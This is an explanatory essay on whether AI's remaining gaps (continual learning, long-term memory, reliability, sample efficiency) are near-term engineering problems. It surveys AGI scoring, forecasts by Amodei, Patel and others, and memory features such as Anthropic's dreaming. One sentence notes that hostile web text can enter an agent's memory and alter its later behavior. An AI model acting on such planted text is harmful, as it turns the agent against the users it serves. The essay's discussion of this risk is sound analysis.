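# Are the remaining gaps in AI, such as continual learning and reliability, near-term engineering problems?

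## What current models lack, and what it means to call a gap an engineering problem

Large language models are the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They outperform most people at many reading, mathematics and programming tasks, but an assistant built on one does not get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does. Some forecasters still expect transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that could change the economy and science about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by doing most of the work people do. Many of these forecasts assume that developers will soon supply what the models still lack, chiefly learning on the job, long-term memory, consistent reliability and the ability to learn from little data. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what kind of problems these are, and judging that requires understanding how a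 model learns.

### How a model is made and used

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text, split into word pieces called tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. If the network gave that token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training lowers the average error over the whole collection. The network learns facts and grammar without anyone entering them, because they help with prediction, and they end up spread across the weights.

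Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and further training turns it into an assistant. Part of this further training uses people's ratings of the model's answers. Another part, which has become more important since 2024, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, such as a math problem with a known answer or code that must pass certain tests. An automatic check grades each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make what the model did in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, but the method requires an automatic check and many attempts.

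Once the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing. As the AI news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a released model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The contents of its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time, do change from one use to the next. Some windows now hold one or two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels' worth. A model can get better at a task by using an example or a correction in the window, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement lasts only until the session ends, and the next session begins with an empty window.

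Suppose a bookkeeper asks such an assistant on Monday to draft a client's monthly report. The draft runs to the 31st, but this client closes its books on the 25th. She points this out, and the assistant gets the date right for the rest of the afternoon because her correction is in its context. On Tuesday she opens a new session and asks for a revised report. The new draft runs to the 31st again, because the model's weights haven't changed and the new context doesn't include her correction.

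Many products partly compensate for this by writing notes to a separate database and putting them back into the context window later. Transformer compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison slightly undersells notes, since one would have fixed Tuesday's report, but human memory does work differently. Downes (2026) writes in *What is agent memory?* that in people "the model is the memory", because the same tissue that does the thinking changes with every experience and there is no separate file to consult.

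### The four gaps

On Tuesday the bookkeeper ran into the model's lack of *long-term memory*, the ability to keep and use information across sessions, whether in the weights or in outside storage.

*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after release, without the loss of earlier abilities. After a year with her client, the bookkeeper has learned more than facts about it. She notices when an invoice looks odd, and she will pick up the next client faster. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that current models cannot necessarily learn a new field as efficiently as one would hope, given all the tasks they have trained on. Authors disagree on whether continual learning requires changing the weights. Transformer defines learning as the updating of weights, so by its definition a model with frozen weights does no continual learning. On a looser definition,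 an assistant that keeps good notes already does some. Much of the disagreement about whether the problem is "nearly solved" comes from these different definitions.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats or varies the task, as distinct from its average or best performance. Even with the note about the 25th in its context window, the assistant might use the wrong date in one report out of twenty. Despite the 95% success rate, somebody would then have to check all twenty. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that reliability might be the hardest challenge for deep learning.

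*Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5* gives the example of people learning to drive in a few dozen hours, but warns that the phrase may be a crude label for a mix of different skills. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser quotes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. A model may be very sample-inefficient in training, needing vast amounts of text to set its weights, yet efficient once trained, picking up a new rule from a single sentence in its context.

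The gaps depend on one another. A job supplies little data: the bookkeeper's client produces twelve monthly reports a year, each with a few remarks and no automatic check on whether the report was right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs many attempts and immediate verdicts. A model that is to learn the job through its weights therefore needs sample efficiency, the ability to learn from a dozen reports what training now teaches over a great many tries. The update must also leave the model's other abilities intact, since training a network on something new can destroy earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Reliability depends partly on learning, because much of what makes an experienced worker dependable is knowledge of one workplace's exceptions, which no public text contains.

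Memory must also be reliable. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of models that act through software tools, points out that an agent on a long task must store and update its goals, commitments and facts without accumulating contradictions, and that outdated or poor entries can come to dominate its decisions. For example, an assistant that saves the wrong closing date can keep repeating the mistake. Hostile text from a web page can also enter the memory and alter the agent's behavior in later sessions.

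### An attempt at measurement

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure what current models lack. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The tests for each ability adapt those that psychologists give to people, supplemented by existing AI benchmarks.

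| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the only row in which both models scored zero, and they did so on every part. The tests take place in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. A model might see a phone number and have to reproduce it after 48 hours' worth of other experience, or learn a procedure for cleaning up a data set and carry it out on request a week later. In one item, which closely resembles the bookkeeper's problem, a user states a preference or corrects the model,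 and the model must follow that rule without a reminder after a week's worth of experience.

That zero is unsurprising given the design. With frozen weights, an empty context window and no tools, the model has nowhere to keep the phone number, so improvements in mathematics or vision could not have raised the score. Adding an outside store makes recall possible. On LongMemEval, a test of recall across many chat sessions, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reports about 1% for the small model GPT-4o-mini with no memory system, whereas *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts published memory systems at 68% to 85%, depending on the model and the version of the test. However, every answer in LongMemEval was explicitly stated in an earlier chat, so a high score shows that a system can find the closing date again but doesn't measure whether it has become a better bookkeeper.

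Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval from databases "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength to compensate for a weakness. They argue that long contexts in particular fail on tasks with weeks of accumulated material, but their scores do not test this claim.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights behind the total of 57, because a system that retains nothing from one session to the next loses only 10 points in 100. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which a zero lowers much more than it lowers an ordinary average. GPT-5's two marks for memory retrieval, 67% for fluency and 0% for avoiding invented answers, have an ordinary average of 33.5 and a geometric one of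 0.1. The list also doesn't cover all four gaps. It has no heading for consistency over repeated trials, and it includes learning from a few tries only in small items, such as a one-point card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning (GPT-5 got no credit for it). Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score does not directly predict automation.

Scores for later models are hard to find. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running inside software that lets it act as an agent, would score higher, especially on memory, but he doubted that it would reach 100%.

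Models have since moved well past both. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra's most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out even the goal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. So within a session, in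 games with fixed rules, a model can now learn from less experience than a typical person does, but it still doesn't retain what it learned after the session ends. The consultancy Forrester makes this point in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* ("The learning dies with the run"), though it argues that Astra still qualifies as AGI.

### Three things "an engineering problem" can mean

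Calling one of these gaps an engineering problem may mean that a known method will close it, given more computing power, more data and careful refinement. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) make this claim about hallucinations in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, so ordinary engineering can evidently lower the rate. This kind of claim is easy to check by plotting the error rate against the resources used. If the claim is true, errors should fall steadily as the same method is given more resources.

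The speaker may instead mean that the method does not exist yet but will be found within deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The usual precedent is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in 2024, building on existing language models rather than replacing them. Khoja and Hiscott expect continual learning to need a "standard breakthrough" of about that size, and think it is the only gap on their list that does. This kind of gap has no trend to extrapolate, and there may be no visible progress until somebody finds the method.

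A third position is that the gap is not an engineering problem in either sense and that closing it requires a different kind of system. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. These agents could still use neural networks, because Sutton thinks a changed training algorithm can fix catastrophic forgetting, but they would not have separate periods of training and use.

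The three claims are easy to confuse. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that there are many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" that could perhaps deliver continual learning. But an idea that nobody has yet shown to work in a full-sized model is a new method, not just more scale and polish, even if its parts are familiar. A solution within deep learning would not necessarily come soon, because it could still require a paradigm shift. Khoja and Hiscott's own example of such a shift, the pretrained Transformer on which today's language models rest, was developed within deep learning. Many people also hold one view about reliability and another about continual learning.

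Whether a gap has to close at all is a separate question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks language models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at about their present level and never gained continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* similarly allows that a model may find something new in a field even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently.

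Anyone who thinks the gaps must close and still forecasts transformative AI within a few years has to allow time for any discovery still needed, for building and training large models that use it, and for those models to spread through the economy. If known methods are enough, no time is needed for a discovery, and the forecaster can extend existing trends. If one more method is needed, the forecast is still plausible provided the method arrives quickly and works with the models, chips and data centers that companies already have. If a different kind of learner is needed, it would have to go from small experiments to the scale of today's systems in the same few years, and trends from current systems would be of little use in predicting how fast it could do so.

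Khoja's forecast assumes one standard breakthrough and ordinary engineering everywhere else. He gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the Hendrycks scale by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted his essay with Hiscott, he added that newer models had made him more confident. Some forecasters expect AI to speed up the work. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon after. In that case, models that still lack the missing method would have to help find it.

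## The case that the gaps will close within a few years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the fullest public case for this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel repeatedly raised models' inability to learn on the job, which he considers a major obstacle. Amodei replied that the learning models already do, in training and in the context window, may be enough by itself to produce "a country of geniuses in a data center". By this he means AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any software available to a person doing digital work.

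### Amodei's argument

The case starts from "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis," a document Amodei wrote in 2017. He listed seven things that determine how capable a network becomes: computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that stays useful at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. He argued that clever new methods matter little by comparison. When a model can't do something, anyone who accepts this view will suspect that its training was too small or too narrow.

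Amodei's main evidence comes from pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of what he remembers as fan fiction. Getting better at predicting those stories did not make a model much better at predicting other text. For GPT-2, the company used a broad sample of the web, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it for. Amodei recalls typing in a list of house sizes and prices and watching the model continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, though not very well.

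Amodei expects reinforcement learning to repeat this history. Developers began with math contests, where scores rose by about the same amount each time they multiplied the training by a fixed factor. They then added code, and now many other kinds of task. Patel was suspicious of this effort, in which AI companies pay for practice environments that teach a model to use Excel or a web browser. He had argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this approach makes no sense if a system that learns like a person is close. Amodei answers that the Excel lessons are there to add variety, as individual web pages do in pretraining, and that enough variety should produce skills that carry over to software the model has never seen. He says that training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models at tasks without them. He admits to one basic doubt, about how far this transfer goes,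 and says it might not extend to planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel.

Such training cannot teach a model one client's closing date. Amodei relies on the context window for this kind of local knowledge. He compares in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term," and estimates that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. In his example, a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei says that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

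Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code is itself a written record of what the team has learned. Amodei thought this supported his view, since it means that reading can replace months of experience. That works only where somebody has written the experience down, and the bookkeeper has never recorded what makes one of her client's invoices look odd to her. For jobs like hers, Amodei would have the model gather the material itself. To edit Patel's videos, it would look through his earlier interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, study past edits and question the staff. The model would have to use a computer reliably to do this, and Amodei named reliable computer use as one of the things holding back deployment. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months, and he seems to expect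 continued progress of the same kind to close the rest of that reliability gap.

Amodei thinks trained skills and in-context learning together "may just be enough," and he is sure they would bring in trillions of dollars even if gaps remained. If they fall short, he sees "a good chance" that Anthropic will solve continual learning within a year or two. He said there were several ideas for doing so but described only one, a longer context window, which he called an engineering problem. The model keeps intermediate results in the chips' memory for every token in the window, so a much longer window needs much more memory. Users also report that models get worse as the window fills. Amodei thinks this may happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers long ones.

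If a million tokens hold about a week of learning, six months on a job would take about 26 million, more than ten times what a window of one or two million holds. The fallback therefore depends, like the main argument, on models making good use of very long contexts, unless one of the ideas Amodei kept to himself works differently. This makes the fallback less helpful, because both could fail for the same reason.

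### What his probabilities refer to

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%. The remaining 10% is split about evenly between outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the possibility that models never fully master tasks that nobody can check. Later in the interview he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%," so it is better read as near-certainty than as a careful estimate.

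Amodei was much less sure about the near term. Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human video editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei tied this to the arrival of the country of geniuses and guessed one to two years, perhaps one to three. He called that a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing." He therefore thought Patel was about as likely as not to still prefer the human in early 2029, the end of that range. He was more confident about end-to-end software engineering, which he expected in one or two years, barring outside shocks. He gave no number for continual learning as a method.

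### Why this camp trusts scale

Patel also asked why continual learning should be the last obstacle. Hardly anyone had talked about it a couple of years earlier, and once researchers solve it they might notice something else that people can do and models can't. Amodei replied that scaling had overcome apparent obstacles before. Critics used to say that networks could handle syntax but not meaning, or that they could not reason. These looked like separate research problems, but larger models trained on more data turned out to be good at code and math. He thinks continual learning "might not be a barrier at all," although he accepts that some barriers are real, such as the need for data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, goes further, saying that with continued scaling "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free."

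The precedent is a good guide to abilities that a network can acquire in training. Remembering on Tuesday what a client corrected on Monday isn't one of them, because training before release can't include what a client says afterward. Scale can make a model better at using notes or guessing what the client wants, and that may be enough for many jobs.

The other part of the general argument is that developers can afford inefficient training. Amodei concedes that models need trillions of tokens where people manage with far fewer words, and calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution that shaped the brain, since a network starts from random weights and a baby does not. A developer also pays for this inefficiency only once. In Amodei's made-up example, a company spends $1 billion training a model that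 brings in $4 billion the next year. If customers used that model ten billion times, training would add ten cents to the cost of each use. A human bookkeeper learns more efficiently, but only she can use what she learned, while every copy of a model has whatever the first copy learned. The argument works for skills that millions of customers share, such as accounting rules, but not for knowledge of one client's habits, which is used for twelve reports a year and is of no use to anyone else.

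Recent disclosures support Amodei's claim that pretraining still improves models. OpenAI and then Anthropic published records of their pretraining loss, the average prediction error, in late November and early December 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a sharply lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. That is less than people tend to assume, so better data and training methods probably contributed more to the improvement than size did. A lower loss means that models learn more before release, but it does not directly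 affect what they learn afterward.

### Douglas's forecast for 2026

In August 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, went further in a No Priors podcast episode about predictions for 2026, forecasting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" that year. Transformer reports that some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something the rest of the field didn't.

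These are the main memory and learning features against which to check the forecast, as they stood in early December 2026:

| Feature | What carries over to later sessions | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the Claude app | A summary of past chats, which the user can read and edit | No |
| Claude Code's automatic memory | Notes, with an index that loads at the start of each session | No |
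| Memory and "dreaming" in Claude Managed Agents | Notes that the model writes and later reorganizes | No |
| Customer tuning of Google's Gemini | A small set of extra weights | Only the extra ones |
| Google's "sleep" framework (research) | Knowledge moved into slower-changing weights | Yes |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that the Claude app keeps a separate memory for each project so that confidential work doesn't leak into other conversations. He says OpenAI had added the same separation to ChatGPT a few weeks earlier.

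On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming for developers who build agents on its systems, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported. The agent writes notes while it works, and the system keeps full transcripts. Between sessions, a scheduled process gives Claude the notes and a batch of transcripts to reread. Claude checks the notes against the transcripts, corrects them, merges duplicates and looks for patterns that no single session would reveal, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. In the bookkeeper's case, it might find a note with the 31st as the closing date, see in the transcript that she had corrected it to the 25th, and update the note. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that developers can approve the changes before they take effect, and that completion rates for the legal AI company Harvey's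 agents rose about sixfold in its own tests.

A dream produces a revised set of files. The developer guide *Claude Managed Agents* calls it "an ordinary memory store," which the developer attaches to future sessions. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic expressly excluded weight changes from its definition of memory when it explained the design in *The components of agent memory* (2026). All the learning happens through the context window, which fits Amodei's main argument.

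Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers add to a model's weights through low-rank adaptation, which trains a thin layer of additional weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook and points out that it suits small updates better than large new skills. The customer also has to prepare the data and start the training, so the model doesn't learn from its work as it goes.

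The sleep framework comes closest to what Douglas seemed to promise. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that updates some blocks of weights often and others rarely. During a sleep phase, the model switches on unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, which leaves the older weights undisturbed. It then "dreams" by writing its own practice material and rehearsing the new knowledge with reinforcement learning. Dreaming in Google's framework therefore changes the model itself, whereas Anthropic uses the word for Claude editing its files. Behrouz and colleagues tested the method on absorbing facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and continual learning, and they present their way of transferring knowledge as a proof of concept.

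None of this is a widely used model that keeps updating its weights from the work it does. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presented the method on October 27, 2026, starts by observing that deployed language models "remain largely static." If Douglas's forecast requires a widely used model that keeps learning in this way, it had not come true by early December, with less than four weeks of the year left.

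Even a company with a working method for continual learning might hesitate to release it because of safety concerns. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) said that continual learning agents might soon be widely used, and warned that many methods for aligning models assume a base model that doesn't change. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted by Transformer, worries that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Amodei himself has suggested that leaving continual learning out could be one way to keep AI systems safe.

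### What would count as "satisfying"

Douglas's forecast is hard to score because the field has no agreed test for continual learning. If an assistant that keeps good notes counts as learning continually, the forecast was true before 2026 began. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a far higher standard in Transformer. A system would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encounters, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. Specialists also disagree about what the field should have been measuring. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

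One reply is to measure improvement directly, whatever the mechanism. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. He proposes comparing it with an identical agent whose memory is wiped after every task, on accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. A new benchmark, Continual-ARC, also tests whether agents improve through experience. Memory doesn't always help. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which an agent that added notes but never revised or deleted them scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, against 0.31 for an agent with no memory. *When Memories Get Good* nevertheless predicts that learning through notes will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027" as models get better at handling their memories, without a theoretical breakthrough.

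When Patel asked whether robots would need humanlike learning, Amodei answered that the skill could come from continual learning, from broader training or from the context window, and that "it doesn't actually matter which way." His answer implies that an AI's performance on the job is a better test than inspecting its weights. In the video editor example, the gap has closed for that job if Patel would be as willing to keep the AI as the human after six months, even if everything the AI learned is in a folder of notes.

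## The case that at least one further method is needed first

Patel doubts that a folder of notes could ever get an AI that far. He expects developers to close the remaining gaps with neural networks, but he thinks someone must first find a way for a model to learn on the job. Several well-known researchers hold some version of this middle view. Patel has been giving dates for his forecasts since June 2025, and the dates have changed much more than his diagnosis of the problem.

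### The saxophone lesson

Patel writes in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build podcast tools with language models. He wanted the models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays. He rated them "5/10" at these tasks, which impressed him, but they stayed at 5/10. They did improve within a session. After the model suggested several bad paragraphs, Patel would rewrite one and show it the result, and its next suggestion would be good. This improvement did not carry over to the next session.

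Patel compares refining a prompt to teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker with no practice. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he extended the analogy to models that write notes for themselves. Each student now writes the notes for the next, but even an endless line of students never produces a text that lets a beginner play well on the first try.

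The saxophone analogy works best for skills that people can't put into words. But a beginner lacks almost all the skills needed, whereas a model that receives the bookkeeper's notes already knows accounting. The model is more like a trained musician joining a new band, who may need little beyond the set list. Notes can easily record the client's closing date, though perhaps not the bookkeeper's ability to spot an odd invoice. One of Patel's examples falls in between. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary that replaced the full session left out the reason for it. A summary that included the reason would have prevented this.

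Patel also considered retraining the model. A developer can use reinforcement learning to improve it at a particular job, but somebody has to build practice tasks and checks for each part of that job. His human editors became good without these, by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A smarter model might turn his general feedback into exercises for itself, but he thought this sounded "really hard". He therefore guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies would automate white-collar jobs within five years even if progress stopped, because they could easily collect data on each job.

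### From 2032 to a sketch of late 2027

In June 2025 Patel gave AI a 50% chance of doing his small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave it the same chance of learning any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to existing models, but seven years seemed long enough to find one, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He also pointed out that simple-looking ideas take time to get working. For example, reasoning models arrived about two years after GPT-4, although the method behind them is easy to describe.

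He made even bets on particular dates but thought a wide range was possible. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing more than fourfold a year, which he thought could not continue past 2030. After that, progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms, and the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would fall. For this reason, he took seriously both AGI in 2028 and a fairly normal world into the 2040s.

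By December 2025, Patel was predicting that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected gradual progress rather than a single breakthrough, as with in-context learning, which GPT-3 had demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving five years later. He thought some company would release a weak first version of continual learning in 2026 and its rivals would soon copy it. Anthropic's dreaming feature and Google's sleep framework both appeared that year, but the first only edits notes and the second is still research, so the forecast has been only partly right. Patel also expected that by 2030 continual learning would have improved a great deal, but models still wouldn't be able to do all knowledge work because of other gaps he had not yet thought of.

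Dwarkesh Patel's mid-2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives the opposing case more credit. Like Amodei, he accepts that developers can afford inefficient training and that models are getting better at learning within a session. He still thinks models have to store what they learn in their weights. A context that grows with every user and every month would need too much memory, and people don't learn that way. They forget most of what happens each day and keep the few insights that matter. An AI company also uses 30% to 50% of its computing power to serve customers, and none of that work improves the model.

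Two things had changed since he saw no obvious way to do it. He now thought several methods should work, including self-distillation, which trains a model without the session in its context to match the predictions the same model makes with the session in its context. Reinforcement learning had also produced agents competent enough to be worth trying on unfamiliar work, where they could gain experience.

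Patel combines these in a sketch of the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week, and on Friday the person gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains the week's lessons into the base model, perhaps through self-distillation or by having it rehearse in simulations it has built of the user's work. The next week the model can handle tasks slightly further from its original training, and the cycle repeats until most of its improvement comes from use. Beren Millidge, who heads technical work at the AI company Zyphra, had earlier suggested something similar. As Patel relates it, specialized agents would do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model.

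The sketch describes an early working version, so it fits his earlier estimate of 5 to 10 years for a human-level version. The sketch also depends on a model learning something lasting from a single week, although models need far more data to learn than people do.

### Would companies build in skills if a better learner were near?

Patel argued in December 2025 that if models will soon learn on the job, companies are wasting their money on practice environments, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He quotes Millidge, who compared the spending to the era of expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples instead. Millidge took the need for so many examples as a sign that models lacked the core of learning, and this moved him slightly toward longer timelines.

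But spending on skills can pay off even if a better learner is only two years away. Skills that cost *C* to build in, earn *m* a year and stay useful for *T* years are profitable whenever *mT* is greater than *C*. Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (August 2026) that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a supplier of such training material. Suppose a company spends that much and the skills bring in an extra $1.5 billion a year (an invented figure). After two years it has made $3 billion, so it comes out ahead even if the skills are then useless. The spending therefore suggests that AI companies don't expect a humanlike learner within a few months, but it doesn't show whether they expect one in two years or in ten.

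A company that isn't sure of the date has another reason to spend, since customers will go to a rival whose model can already use Excel. Spending on data as a hedge is also fairly cheap. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses in the same interview that AI companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would halt without it. He is right that a small expense can be essential, but his dilemma relies on inferring what companies believe from what they spend, and a company can spend a small amount as a hedge without strongly believing it will be needed.

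Part of the argument holds whatever AI companies believe about the future. Patel agrees that it makes sense to teach every copy of a model at once to use browsers and other common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills that only one workplace needs. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel argues that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that no one will build a training program for that task and then another for the laboratory's next small task.

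A reader commenting on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that practice environments might themselves produce a better learner, because a model trained on enough different tasks may pick up the general skill of learning new ones. The reader proposed testing whether models trained on more environments learn unfamiliar tasks faster after release, with no further training. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 would be consistent with such an effect, though the scores don't show which part of its training was responsible. Even a clear positive result would concern only learning within a session, and the macrophage problem also requires the model to remember the slides a month later.

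### Other researchers who think something is missing

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, pointed to a different weakness when Patel interviewed him in November 2025 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called the models' generalization "inadequate", meaning that they apply too little of what they learn to new situations, where people do much better. He also suspects that researchers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, perhaps unintentionally. He offers this, together with poor generalization, as a possible explanation for why models do well on benchmarks but disappoint their users. According to Transformer, Sutskever also agreed with Patel about continual learning. If he is right about generalization, adding more training tasks will mostly improve a model at those tasks, and better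 generalization will require new research.

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in October 2025 that really useful agents were about a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were tractable but hard. He made this estimate before agents improved greatly in 2026, so it is better evidence of how the problem looked to an experienced researcher at the time than of how much work remains.

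In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if 2036 arrived without superintelligence, and without a war or a ban to explain it. Millidge said that models might keep mastering whatever people put into a benchmark or a training environment without ever generalizing beyond it, while continual learning turned out to be extremely hard. But he thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice. This is a more hopeful view of reinforcement learning than the one Patel had quoted from him nine months earlier.

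John Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model comes out, people are amazed and call it AGI, and after a month or so of use it starts to feel dumb. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but is then limited overall by the areas where it is still weak, such as its judgment or its ability to check its own work. This is why a model that writes far more code than a researcher doesn't make the researcher a hundred times as productive. Schulman said it was hard to predict how many more times the cycle would repeat.

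His cycle describes GPT-6 Astra's reception that month well, but it doesn't by itself show that a new method is needed. Ordinary progress would look much the same if each model removed some weaknesses and users then raised their standards. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, asked more directly how far the present recipe, a Transformer with reinforcement learning on top, is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

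### Having AI find the missing method

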